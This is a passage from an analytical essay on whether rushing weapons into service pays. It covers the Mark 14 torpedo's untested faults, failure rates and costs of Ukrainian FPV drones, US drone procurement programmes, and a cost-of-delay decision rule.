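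One success in two shots is weak evidence of a torpedo's reliability. A torpedo that worked only one time in five would produce at least one success in two shots 36 per cent of the time. In twenty shots, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of working at least half the time.

The main reason for stopping live shots was money. A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, and a live shot destroyed it. From 1923 to 1934 the Navy's whole budget averaged less than $350 million a year. Ten live shots a year would have cost $100,000, or about 0.03 per cent of that. Targets were also hard to get. In the early 1930s the head of the Navy offered the Bureau an old destroyer, but he forbade a live warhead and wanted the Bureau to pay for raising the ship if it sank. The Bureau declined, although the destroyer was due to be scrapped.

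Efforts to save money also made the cheaper tests misleading. Engineers gave practice torpedoes a light head so that they would float at the end of a run, so the tests did not show the effect of the heavy warhead. Crews set practice shots to pass under the target ship, and nobody checked how far under they went. Newport measured depth with a recording instrument, but water flow lowered the pressure at the instrument by almost the same amount as at the torpedo's own depth sensor in the tail. The torpedo therefore appeared to run at the right depth.

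Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, which would have shown the true depth. But the nets were expensive to use and did not hang straight in a current. When a net and the recorder gave different depths, the engineers believed the recorder. They had some reason to distrust a single net, but they could have checked the discrepancy with more shots in calmer water.

The fleet could not test the Mark 6 magnetic exploder because the Bureau kept it secret. The Bureau feared that an enemy who learned of it would find a countermeasure, so it issued the fleet a similar exploder without the magnetic part. Most submariners did not know the magnetic version existed until the summer of 1941. Britain, Germany and Italy had their own magnetic exploders by the time war broke out in Europe. If the Navy had let crews use the Mark 6 in ordinary practice, they would have tried it hundreds of times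 at little extra cost, since practice torpedoes were already passing under ships.

The Navy had several warnings. In 1938 half of a destroyer command's torpedoes malfunctioned off California, and many came up with mud on their noses from hitting the sea bed 90 feet down. The Bureau's investigator blamed poor maintenance or rough handling. The following year a physicist spent about a week at Newport, found four causes of early explosions and reported that the engineers were not using proper tests. The corrections the Bureau ordered were not enough. In October 1941 Newport found that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but did not tell the submarine commands.

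### Nets, a cliff and a crane

Captains suspected the torpedo almost at once. The *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four targets on 24 December 1941 and all missed, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*. In the first weeks of fighting around Luzon in the Philippines, submarines made 45 attacks with at least 96 torpedoes and sank three ships.

The Bureau sent a team to investigate in January 1942. Matthews reports that the team inspected the torpedoes and interviewed crews but did no test firing, and that it blamed maintenance, training and timid captains. New tests at Newport that February and March again showed an error of only four feet.

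Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Western Australia, used fishing nets to test how deep the torpedoes ran. Beginning on 20 June 1942, his crews fired them through nets moored near Albany and measured the height of the holes. The torpedoes had run about 11 feet too deep. The Bureau criticised his method, but after the head of the Navy intervened, it ran new tests and acknowledged on 1 August that the torpedoes ran ten feet too deep. Captains could correct for the error immediately by setting their torpedoes ten feet shallower.

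The magnetic exploder stayed in use for another year. The *Sargo*'s captain had switched off the magnetic part on his first patrol and got into trouble for it. Other captains did the same in secret and falsified their reports, which deprived the Bureau of evidence it needed. A report in mid-1943 listed only nine failures of the contact mechanism among more than 1,800 torpedoes, and the Bureau took such figures as proof that its weapon was sound. On 24 June 1943 (24 July according to the official history), Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic part. Submarines under a separate command in the South West Pacific kept using it for at least five more months.

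A month after Nimitz's order, the *Tinosa* stopped a large Japanese tanker with its first torpedoes, then fired nine more from an almost ideal position, but none of the nine exploded. The captain took his last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where inspectors found nothing wrong with it.

Lockwood, who had by then moved to Pearl Harbor, had a submarine fire three live torpedoes at an underwater cliff in Hawaii on 31 August. Two exploded. A diver attached a line to the unexploded warhead of the third, and experts who took it apart found the damaged firing mechanism. Lockwood's staff then used a crane to drop warheads filled with sand onto steel plates. About 70 per cent of the exploders failed when they hit squarely. The height of the drop was much more likely 90 feet than the 900 feet given in the official history, because an object falling 90 feet reaches about 45 knots, close to the torpedo's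 speed.

Workshops at Pearl Harbor made lighter aluminium parts, which put less force on the guides, and submarines began receiving corrected exploders that autumn. The Bureau, which had found the same fault in its own tests against armour plate, adopted the lighter part and added a stronger spring.

The torpedo's depth and contact faults were easy to find once somebody tried a realistic test, and these trials needed no new science or equipment. With a failure rate of 70 per cent, three drops would have had a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one failure, and Newport could have made them in any year after it had a 46-knot torpedo. Liberty ship hulls, by contrast, might have passed six months of trials.

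*Damn the torpedoes*, a study from Montana State University, uses theories about high-risk technology and about how experts come to accept a fact to argue that the Navy's denial was inevitable. The German navy's experience offers some support, since its torpedoes had nearly the same three faults and its shore staff responded in much the same way. But Lockwood, who served in the same navy as the Bureau's engineers, measured the depth error within weeks of taking command. Even if Newport could not be expected to doubt its own work, the Navy could have given the testing to someone else.

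### The cost of the missing tests

Nobody can directly count the sinkings lost to faulty torpedoes, because a captain who saw no explosion usually could not tell a defect from bad aim. Aim mattered a great deal. Some captains reported hits with more than 60 per cent of their shots, while others in the same waters with the same equipment hit with less than 10 per cent.

A rough range is still possible. American submarines sank 1.4 million gross tons of Japanese merchant shipping between December 1941 and August 1943. If the faults prevented a share *f* of the sinkings that sound torpedoes would have achieved, the missed tonnage was

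1.4 million × *f* ÷ (1 − *f*)

The last column of the table assumes an average of 5,000 tons per ship.

| Share of sinkings prevented | Tonnage missed | Ships missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 160,000 | about 30 |
| 25% | about 470,000 | about 90 |
| 50% | 1.4 million | 280 |

The estimate in the highest row is probably too high. The official history credits submarine torpedoes with about 5 million tons over the whole war. Subtracting the 1.4 million tons sunk before the corrections leaves 3.6 million for the last two years, or about 150,000 tons a month, compared with 67,000 before. If better torpedoes explained the whole increase, the faults would have prevented about 55 per cent of the sinkings that working torpedoes would have achieved in the early period. But the Navy also had more submarines and more experienced captains by the later period, and the two totals may not count the same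 kinds of ship. The magnetic exploder also sank some of the 1.4 million tons, and the Navy would have lost those sinkings if it had switched the exploder off in 1941 without correcting the contact mechanism.

Even the lowest figure in the table is large compared with the cost of testing. Fifty live torpedoes would have cost $500,000, about a third of what Admiral Land expected to pay for one simple cargo ship in 1940. The 96 torpedoes fired off Luzon cost nearly twice as much. Sinking one extra merchant ship would have more than repaid the cost of the tests.

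The magnetic exploder would have been the hardest part to test, because the Navy would have had to take targets and torpedoes to several latitudes. The Navy might still have failed to make the device reliable, as the British and Germans failed to do with theirs. But the tests would at least have shown the Navy that it should stop depending on the exploder. Matthews argues that submarines no longer needed it anyway. The Navy had wanted it for sinking battleships, but by the 1930s submarines' main targets were going to be merchant ships, which had no special protection against torpedoes.

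Skipping the tests saved a trivial amount of money and no time, and was therefore a dominated choice in all but the strictest sense. Admiral William Blandy, who became the Bureau's chief in 1941, came close to saying so during the war. He told Newport that much of its current work "could and should have been accomplished years ago", and ordered it not to adopt any new torpedo device without a test in realistic conditions.

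### Were torpedoes too scarce to test?

The best defence of the Navy is that by 1941 it had too few torpedoes to spare any for testing. Factories were making only about 60 submarine torpedoes a month at the start of 1942, according to Military History Online's *Fizzling Fish and Hidebound Bureucrats*. Submarines sailed with two-thirds of a full load and orders not to waste torpedoes. A Japanese air raid on a base in the Philippines destroyed 233 in December 1941. This defence does not cover the years before the shortage, when most of the testing should have happened.

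Saving torpedoes by forgoing live tests was not justified in wartime either. Submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat by the time Lockwood set up his nets. If the Navy had used 20 of those, about ten days' production, for live tests in January 1942, the other 780 would have had to be only 2.6 per cent more effective to sink as many ships as the 800 did. Correcting the depth alone would very probably have achieved that.

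Several of the most useful tests would have used up fewer than 20 torpedoes. Lockwood's first net shot carried an exercise head, which made the torpedo recoverable, and the crane drops needed only exploders and warheads full of sand. The shortage was a reason to test sooner, because every dud wasted a weapon that the Navy could not quickly replace. In the summer of 1943, the submarines *Tinosa* and *Haddock* fired 20 torpedoes at two tankers they had already damaged, and none exploded.

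## Drones in Ukraine and the American effort to copy their pace

Like the Mark 14 torpedo, the small attack drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are single-use weapons that often fail. A submarine captain who saw no explosion could rarely tell a dud from a miss, but a drone pilot watches the flight on video until the signal ends. Both armies also use thousands of these drones a day, so they find faults far faster than the US Navy did with two live shots in fifteen years.

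### Why so many drones miss

The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a four-propeller aircraft that the pilot steers using goggles that show the view from its camera. It carries up to 1.5 kg of explosive and flies straight into its target. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served on a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025 and kept statistics. This table uses his figures from *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025).

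| What happened | Out of 100 flights |
|---|---|
| Drone hit the target and exploded | 43 |
| Drone hit the target but the warhead failed | about 10 |
| Enemy jamming brought it down | 31 |
| Another drone's signal interfered | at least 3 |
| Ukrainian jamming brought it down | about 3 |
| Everything else, such as pilot error, flat batteries and lost signals | about 10 |

The last row is only what remains if no flight belongs in two rows.

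These figures exclude the roughly one quarter of the team's drones that never took off, usually because of a faulty radio receiver or video transmitter. Out of 100 drones delivered, about 75 would fly and 32 would hit and explode. Faulty hardware would account for the loss of about 33, more than the 23 that enemy jamming would bring down. The actual loss to faulty hardware was somewhat smaller, because the team revived some drones with a software update and used others for parts.

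Pilots may matter more than the table suggests. Matlack and Gill (2026), in a report for the London School of Economics, cite an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80 per cent of a mission's success. A good pilot knows how to keep the signal when the drone is near the ground and when jamming makes a flight pointless. Jajcay's commanders sometimes insisted on flying when jamming was almost certain, so bad decisions caused some of the 31 losses.

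One team's record is limited evidence, but national figures allow a rough check. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). Kyiv Independent (2026) reported that monthly hits then rose from 105,800 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. Matlack and Gill expect Ukraine to produce seven million drones in 2026, while a serviceman interviewed in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) says the plan is eight to nine million FPVs alone. If Ukraine produces seven to nine million drones a year, hits would have equalled 14 to 18 per cent of monthly output in January and 27 to 34 per cent in June.

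The June range includes Jajcay's 32 per cent, though this may be a coincidence. The ministry also counts hits by reusable drones that drop bombs, and factories may miss their production targets. Units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on equipment, so they have good reason to claim as many as they can.

Long-range drones do much worse. Unnamed sources in RBC-Ukraine's *More effective than Shaheds* (2026) put the hit rate at 10 to 12 per cent for Ukrainian drones and 3 to 5 per cent for Russian Shaheds. A Ukrainian officer quoted in Defence Blog's *Cheap drones are beating Russia’s billion-dollar air defenses* puts the rate for Ukraine's deep strikes at 20 to 30 per cent and objects to treating the rest as failures. He has a point, because a drone that misses is still useful if it makes the enemy fire an expensive interceptor. Attackers sometimes send more than 100 drones to exhaust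 the defences before the missiles arrive.

### The cost of a hit

The cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by the share of drones that hit. Jajcay puts the materials for one flight at about $500, so at a 43 per cent hit rate each hit costs about $1,160. Counting the drones that never take off at full price raises this to about $1,550. A mortar shell costs less than $100, so a mortar is cheaper if it needs 15 or fewer shells per hit.

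The drone compares better with heavier weapons. Their prices vary between contracts, but suppose that a 155 mm artillery shell costs $3,000 and a guided anti-tank missile costs $100,000. The shell would cost almost twice as much as a drone hit, even if every shell hit its target, and the missile would cost as much as about 65 drone hits. Tanks are harder to destroy than most targets, and an analyst quoted in *Ukraine’s Cheap Drones Are Decimating Russia’s Tanks* (2024) said that killing one can take ten or more FPVs. Ten hits would cost about $15,500, still far less than the missile.

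But many drone hits achieve little. Most of Jajcay's missions were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already struck. At most one flight in ten was a precision strike, so each precision strike cost at least $5,000. He would rather have well-supplied mortars, which work in darkness and bad weather and can hit a target within five minutes, while a drone takes about 15.

His preference assumes that the mortars have ammunition. FPVs appeared in 2023 because Ukraine was short of artillery shells, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine. The alternative to an unreliable drone was therefore often no strike at all, and Watson-Watt's "third best" makes most sense in that situation. Artillery has also become harder to use. Petrov reports in *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls* that older 155 mm shells lack the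 range for crews to fire them from outside the areas where drones search for targets.

### When a tested design arrives too late

A weapon can come too late because the enemy has already learned to stop it. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports figures that the Ukrainian armed forces gave researchers for the GMLRS, an American guided rocket. As Russian air defences adapted, the share of rockets that hit fell from nearly 70 per cent in 2022 to around 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8 per cent in 2025. At that last rate, each hit cost almost nine times as much as in 2022.

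Obsolescence adds to the cost of delay, since every month of testing can use up a month in which the weapon would have worked. Jajcay's figures give a rough break-even delay. If testing removed every take-off fault and every dud warhead, 53 drones in 100 would hit instead of 32. Suppose that a factory builds drones at a steady rate and that the design works for *L* months before the enemy can stop it. Fielding it now and fielding it later produce the same number of hits when

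32 × *L* = 53 × (*L* − delay)

The break-even delay is therefore about 0.4 × *L*, or 24 days for a design that works for two months and about ten weeks for one that works for six.

These delays are long enough for a good deal of testing. Before a drone leaves the factory, its maker can check in minutes that the radio receiver works. The risk of obsolescence is a good reason to skip a year of trials, but it does not justify shipping drones when a quarter of them cannot take off.

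The calculation also assumes that the enemy's defences improve while the drone is still in testing. This is likely if the drone uses the same radio frequencies as thousands of others already at the front. But if the enemy can learn about a new device only by facing it in battle, testing delays the period in which the device is useful without shortening it.

A better design can be worth more than better workmanship. Fibre-optic drones receive the pilot's commands through a thin trailing cable, so jammers cannot block them. Jajcay says that a drone with 10 km of cable costs about twice as much as a radio drone. If the cable removed all the jamming and interference in his table and changed nothing else, the hit rate would rise from 43 to 68 per cent, but the cost per hit would also rise, from about $1,160 to $1,470. The radio drone costs less per hit unless jamming pushes its hit rate below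 about 34 per cent. The cable can also snag on obstacles, and several pilots Jajcay spoke to resisted using it.

### From the front line back to the factory

Pilots usually discover a fault while preparing a drone for launch. They try a software update, and if that fails they often strip the drone for spare parts. The defence ministry has authorised mobile repair workshops called Nebokray for the armed forces, according to UA.News' *In 2026, DOT contracted for 300% more drones than last year* (2026). The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, has noted that many design changes begin with soldiers in the field.

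Ukraine also lets units choose some of their own equipment. They exchange their points for drones and components in an online market, and the ministry expands production of whatever works best, RBC-Ukraine reports. A maker whose drones keep failing should therefore lose orders, a threat the Soviet army could not make to its tank factories.

How long a correction takes depends on the fault. The American company Anduril says it corrected a software fault in the launch tube of its Altius drone within two days. New hardware takes longer, but Ukraine's defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, or about 190 a month. Makers don't need to retrofit a weapon that lasts for one flight, because the corrected version replaces the old stock once units have used it up. By contrast, about 1,000 Liberty ships had to go back to a yard for their crack-stopping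 slots.

A lack of standards slows this process. More than 160 Ukrainian companies make FPVs, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). A military unit may receive drones from many of these companies, each of which uses its own parts and methods, so a repair that works on one drone may not work on another.

Parts are also scarce. Jajcay writes that fibre-optic drones were chronically in short supply because Ukraine could produce only a limited amount of the cable. Russia has invested heavily in such drones, but the Kyiv Independent reports that the price of its cable has risen sharply from about $300 for a 50 km spool. Fewer targets justify using the cable as its price rises.

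Warheads deserve stricter testing than the rest of the drone. In Jajcay's figures, nearly one in five warheads that reached a target failed to explode. A fuse made so carelessly might also go off while a soldier is attaching it, leaving him worse off than if he had no drone.

### Replicator and the test failures of 2025

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of uncrewed aircraft, boats and other systems within two years. They were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough for commanders to accept losing them. Officials drew on Ukraine's experience and hoped to offset China's advantage in ships and missiles. But by the summer of 2025 the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds, according to a former official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025).

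Replicator often chose equipment that was far from ready. Responsible Statecraft, summarising an investigation by the *Wall Street Journal*, says that some systems were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when officials selected them. Others were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to make in quantity. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could control many kinds of drone together, and transferred the programme to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The DoD Office of Inspector General examined whether the first systems met commanders' needs, but its *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) is entirely classified. The public evidence therefore comes mainly from leaks and companies defending their products.

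Several tests went badly in 2025. During a naval trial off California in July, a drone boat stalled, and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, an autonomous boat under tow had accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributes both accidents to a mix of software failures and human error. In November, two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in tests, one after falling 8,000 feet, according to Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. UAS Vision's *Jammed and Confused* describes a trial in Alaska in which one company's drone repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and hit a hill.

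Anduril replied that failure is part of its method. The company said that "we do fail … a lot" and that it runs thousands of tests a year (Chomsky, *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*). It also argued that an 85 per cent solution now is better than a perfect one that arrives too late.

The reply is a good defence of a crash on an empty test range, which destroys one aircraft and may reveal a fault before soldiers depend on it, but a weaker defence of failures in combat. Soldiers in Ukraine's security service stopped using Altius drones in 2024 after finding that they crashed or missed their targets, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. Anduril says it redesigned another drone, the Ghost, after Ukrainian units found its weaknesses. Such feedback is useful, but sending a small batch is enough to get it.

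### What the 2026 trials showed

The Pentagon's newer programme, Drone Dominance, tests drones before ordering them in bulk. It has a budget of $1.1 billion, holds a competition about every six months, and aims to field more than 200,000 attack drones by 2027 (Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*). In the first competition, early in 2026, only 24 per cent of the drones reached 10 km. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* reports that this range test did not include jamming, the enemy's usual countermeasure, so jamming cannot explain the result. The operators' inexperience might explain part of it, since they had only two hours of training on each system, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026).

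In the second competition, in August, all 11 models tested at long range reached 15 km (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). This is encouraging but not directly comparable with the first result, which was a share of drones rather than a count of models. A model might have reached 15 km on one flight and crashed on several others. The organisers also tested the drones against jamming and live fire in separate lanes (ExecutiveGov, *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*), and the share of successful flights there would be more informative.

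The makers were due to finish their first orders within four and a half months, but after more than five they had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones, and only three of 11 companies had finished. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, thinks the likely cause of the delay is a shortage of motors, batteries and other parts that comply with the American ban on Chinese components. If so, cutting tests would not have made the drones arrive much sooner, because makers waiting for parts have time to test the designs they already have.

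American drones are also far more expensive. The programme aims to lower the price from $5,000 to about $3,000. Even at $3,000, a drone that hit every time would cost almost twice as much per hit as Jajcay's unreliable ones.

Ukraine's reasons for haste do not all apply to the United States. Ukrainian units need drones to use immediately, while an American drone bought for a possible war with China may spend years in a warehouse. Because a design may soon become obsolete, Ukraine has reason to field it quickly, but the United States has reason not to buy too many of it. American forces did use one-way attack drones against Iran in 2026 (DroneXL (2026)), so they have some immediate need for them. The large orders may also be worthwhile for building up industry. Roblin writes that officials deliberately used them to encourage companies to make more parts.

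### Where numbers stop making up for faults

An army can send several cheap drones at a target and expect one to get through, but only if the drones fail for different reasons. The table uses Jajcay's 43 per cent hit rate. The last column assumes that enemy jamming, which stopped 31 per cent of his flights, stops all the drones in a group or none of them.

| Drones sent | Chance of a hit if failures are independent | Chance of a hit if jamming stops them all together |
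|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 68% | 59% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 69% |

The last column is probably closer to the truth, because Jajcay found flying "effectively impossible" when jammers were on. After the first few drones, sending more hardly helps.

Shared software can also make many machines fail together, even without enemy action. In May 2025 more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's Lattice software stopped during a naval exercise because they had not followed their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. TechCrunch adds that sailors warned of possible loss of life. If twelve boats each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all fail together is one in a trillion when the failures are independent, but one in ten when a single software fault causes them all. Ukraine's many designs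 make repairs harder, but they offer some protection against such a fault.

The argument also depends on cheap replacements. A Ukrainian drone boat costs close to $250,000, while the autonomous boats the US Navy wants can cost a few million dollars each. One $3 million boat costs as much as 6,000 of Jajcay's drones, so the Navy cannot treat the loss of a boat as casually as the loss of a drone. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) criticises the Navy for fixing the requirements of its largest uncrewed vessels too early, and recommends developing them in stages and making changes based on the results of each stage. That approach is fast, but it does not require building a fleet before the first vessel works.

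Supply, as well as price, can be a reason to want a more reliable weapon. The US Marines chose two munitions that cost much more than ordinary FPVs, and Small Wars Journal (2026) links that choice to where they expect to fight and how they will get supplies. If a unit can carry only ten drones and cannot expect more, it loses a tenth of its strikes each time one fails to take off.

Weapons that choose their own targets are the hardest case because they can fail by attacking the wrong people, whereas an FPV that loses its signal usually just crashes. Suppose a self-targeting drone hits the right target on 60 per cent of flights and a wrong one on 3 per cent, and a wrong strike does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good. The harm would then cancel the benefit, however many drones were sent.

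Tests can measure this risk at a reasonable cost. A maker would need about 300 realistic trials without a wrong strike to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 per cent. Even if every trial destroyed a $5,000 drone, the lost drones would cost $1.5 million, or about 0.14 per cent of the Drone Dominance budget.

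## What separates the cases where haste paid from those where it did not

Governments sometimes rushed one part of a programme sensibly and another part badly, so the table splits the seven cases into ten decisions. The last column gives a verdict on whether each decision was sensible when it was made, with a rough level of confidence.

| What was rushed | Cost of delay | Cost of defects | Repairable in service? | Working alternative? | Verdict; confidence |
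|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ship: welded hulls from new yards | About 2,700 ship-months for each month lost | About 500 to 2,400 ship-months; a few dozen deaths at most | Mostly | Partly: some riveted seams | Sound; high |
| Churchill tank: one year from specification to delivery | No heavy infantry tank if Germany invaded in 1941 | 42% off the road in January 1942 | Mostly | Yes: the Valentine, with thinner armour | Sound; moderate |
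| Covenanter tank: production continued until 1943 | A gap in factory work | About 1,000 more tanks of little use in battle | No | Yes: spare parts, or lending workers to other firms | Wrong after 1941; fairly high |
| T-34 tank: production in evacuated factories, winter 1941–42 | Very few tanks while the Germans were near Moscow | Many breakdowns on the march | Usually, except in a retreat | No | Sound; high |
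| Panther tank: sent to Kursk | 200 tanks missing from an attack Germany could have avoided | 10 of 200 fit to fight after six days | Yes, but slowly | Yes: the Panzer IV | Wrong; fairly high |
| Type XXI submarine: series production without a prototype | More months without a submarine that could fight convoys | About 80 boats by the end of 1944, none fit for action | Only in dock | No, but the army could have used the steel | Probably wrong; low |
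| B-29 bomber: ordered from blueprints | Up to 16 months, perhaps the whole campaign | Engine fires, crashes, months of modifications | Yes, with long queues | No | Sound; fairly high |
| B-29 bomber: sent to bases in China | Most of 800 tons of bombs on Japan | Nine bombers lost without enemy action in two raids | Partly | Yes: targets within reach of India or Australia | Wrong; moderate |
| Mark 14 torpedo: tests skipped before the war | None | Perhaps 30 to 280 merchant ships not sunk | Yes, once the Navy found the faults | Yes: the same torpedo, tested | Wrong; very high |
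| FPV drones in Ukraine | Often no strike at all | A quarter of one team's drones never took off | New batches replace old ones | Sometimes: mortars, if they have shells | Sound; moderate |

### Seven conditions and the cases that strain them

In most of the sound decisions, delay was already doing harm. Submarines were sinking ships in 1942, and Ukrainian units needed munitions. The Churchill tank is a harder case, because Britain only feared an invasion. A feared loss is still a reason to hurry, but its probability is easy to exaggerate. American officials rushed the B-1B bomber to close what they saw as a "window" of vulnerability to the Soviet Union. According to Glass, they authorised production about three years before development testing was due to finish, and serious problems later appeared in its equipment for jamming Soviet radars. The reason for hurrying the Pershing II missile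 to Europe was easier to check, since the Soviet missiles it was meant to counter were already in place.

Haste is also safer when each failure does limited harm, as with most drones. Liberty ships only partly met this condition. A broken hull could kill sailors who would have been safe ashore, but it endangered a few dozen people at most unless the ship was carrying troops. The possible harm therefore depends on how people use the equipment as well as on the fault.

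Users need to be able to report faults, and someone with the power to correct them has to believe the reports. The Mark 14 did not meet these conditions for 21 months. The T-34 fits less well, because it improved even though Stalin suspected crews who reported breakdowns of sabotage. Military inspectors in the factories kept their own count of defects, which partly made up for the distrust. Outside scrutiny can help in the same way, but governments can prevent it. Allison (2026) reports in *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* that the Pentagon that year blocked publication of the annual American report on the F-35 fighter's production and modernisation for the first time in two decades. Engineers may still know about every fault, but a partner country such as Britain will find it harder to check whether anyone is correcting them.

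Retrofits should be possible without stopping production, as they were for the Liberty ship. The B-29 nominally met this condition, but finished bombers queued for modification. Retrofits save time only if the workshops can keep up with the factory. If a factory builds 100 aircraft a month and the workshops can correct only 60, the queue grows by 40 a month, and slowing the factory to 60 would deliver just as many usable aircraft.

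Most of the design should already be mature. An immature design makes it less likely that an early order will produce an early weapon, so the possible gain has to be larger. Since 2018 the Pentagon has run a fast route for new weapons, meant to take no more than five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it up to 2025 began with immature technologies. Nine of the programmes that started with several such technologies made only limited progress in maturing them, and the programmes GAO reviewed were finishing without anything troops could use. The B-29 order was sound even though the design was very immature, because the Air Corps had no alternative and could still have cancelled most of the order.

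Rushed equipment should not displace something that already works against the current enemy. The Panther failed this condition because it used crews and workshops that could have kept Panzer IVs running. The Type XXI met it because the Type VII, which it was meant to replace, no longer worked by mid-1943. The Churchill displaced less than the Panther did, since other factories were still building Valentines.

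Finally, someone has to decide when the emergency is over. Nobody did so in time for the Covenanter. Stopping too early can also be a mistake, because an army that gave up on the Churchill in January 1942 would have lost the good later versions. The decision is even harder in peacetime, when no armistice marks the end of the emergency. Glass writes that the United States seldom used concurrency in peacetime before the 1960s. The Pentagon then encouraged it, turned against it in 1969 after trouble with the C-5 and other programmes, and received advice in 1977 to return to it.

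One solution is a legal limit that applies unless somebody changes it. An American law of 1987 barred major programmes from going beyond low-rate production until they had completed initial operational testing, but it left officials free to begin production early. *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (Army Times, July 2026) reported that the Air Force was choosing to start producing a new radar for the B-52 bomber with "very little development flight testing completed". To justify that, officials would need to show how much harm a few more months with the old radar would do.

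### The decision rule

Let *D* be the loss from each month of delay, *m* the number of months, and *R* the reduction in expected defect losses that those months would buy. Waiting is justified when

*R* > *D* × *m*

The break-even delay is therefore *R* ÷ *D*. All losses have to be in the same unit, such as ship-months, tons or deaths, and *R* should leave out losses that a retrofit would have prevented anyway. If the danger is uncertain, *D* has to account for the probability that it will arrive.

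The rule compares one wait with no wait, so a wait can satisfy it and still be too long. Testers usually find the obvious faults first. In this invented example, each month of delay means 100 fewer tons of cargo.

| Wait | Defect losses avoided | Loss from delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 250 tons | 100 tons | 150 tons |
| 2 months | 370 tons | 200 tons | 170 tons |
| 3 months | 430 tons | 300 tons | 130 tons |
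| 4 months | 450 tons | 400 tons | 50 tons |

Each of the four waits is better than none, but stopping after two months is best. A third month would avoid another 60 tons of losses but give up 100 tons through delay. A government should therefore weigh each additional month of testing as well as the programme as a whole.

If a test can be run during time that would pass anyway, as the torpedo's could have been, *m* is zero and the test is worthwhile whenever it prevents more harm than it costs to run.

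*m* and *R* can be difficult to estimate. Birchler, Groo and Christle point out in their CNA study *Design Build Concurrency* (2009) that some shipyards can deliver only while the water is free of ice. A design that is a few weeks late may delay the ship by two or three months, so *m* can be much longer than the test itself.

Waiting can even make equipment less reliable. An aircraft executive told Birchler and colleagues that delays often force manufacturers to develop new parts, because the threat has changed or the old parts are no longer made. If the new parts are less proven than the old ones, *R* could be negative.

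### Shared defects and misleading averages

*R* is an average, so it can hide a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose an air force has 1,000 aircraft, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing during a campaign. If the failures are independent, it will lose about ten, and the chance of losing more than 20 is well under 1 per cent. Suppose instead that there is a 1 per cent chance that all the aircraft share a fault and fail together. The average loss is still ten aircraft, but the air force will lose either none or all 1,000.

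Losing the whole fleet at once may be far worse than 1,000 separate losses over many years, because the campaign would also fail. If it is 20 times as bad, the expected harm from the shared defect equals 200 separate losses instead of ten.

Counting the lost campaign as well as the lost aircraft can reverse a decision. Suppose testing would cut the chance of the shared failure from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and each month of delay does as much harm as losing 50 aircraft. If only aircraft are counted, testing saves an average of eight, which justifies a delay of up to about five days. With the campaign included, it saves the equivalent of 160 aircraft, and a delay of just over three months would be justified.

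A good service record is also weak evidence about a shared defect. If 1,000 welded ships sail through a warm summer without cracking, their owners still have almost no evidence about how the steel will behave in cold water the following winter.

The Liberty ships shared the same weaknesses in their steel and hatch corners. But a hull broke only when cold, waves and an unfavorable load coincided, so the ships cracked one at a time and the yards could learn from the early failures. Nobody in 1941 could have known that the failures would be spread out. The shipping shortage was so severe that building the ships was still a sound decision, but the officials were luckier than the average losses suggest.

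If testing finds a shared defect early enough, the equipment can be repaired before it becomes dangerous. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter*, an audit from June 2012, describes wing-rib cracks found in durability tests of the F-35. All 63 aircraft in the first four production lots needed a modification. The operating limit was 574 flight hours for the Air Force version and 750 for the version that lands vertically, so mechanics had time to do the work before the ribs became unsafe.

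### Are the famous cases a fair sample?

The ten decisions in the table are not a random sample. People remember the Liberty ship partly because the Allies won and partly because a tanker, often mistaken for one, broke in two beside a city. Weapons that arrived late but worked properly, or that missed the war altogether, are less memorable. We therefore can't use the five sound decisions out of ten to estimate how often haste pays. The seven conditions are also weakly supported, since it is easy to find that many that fit ten cases.

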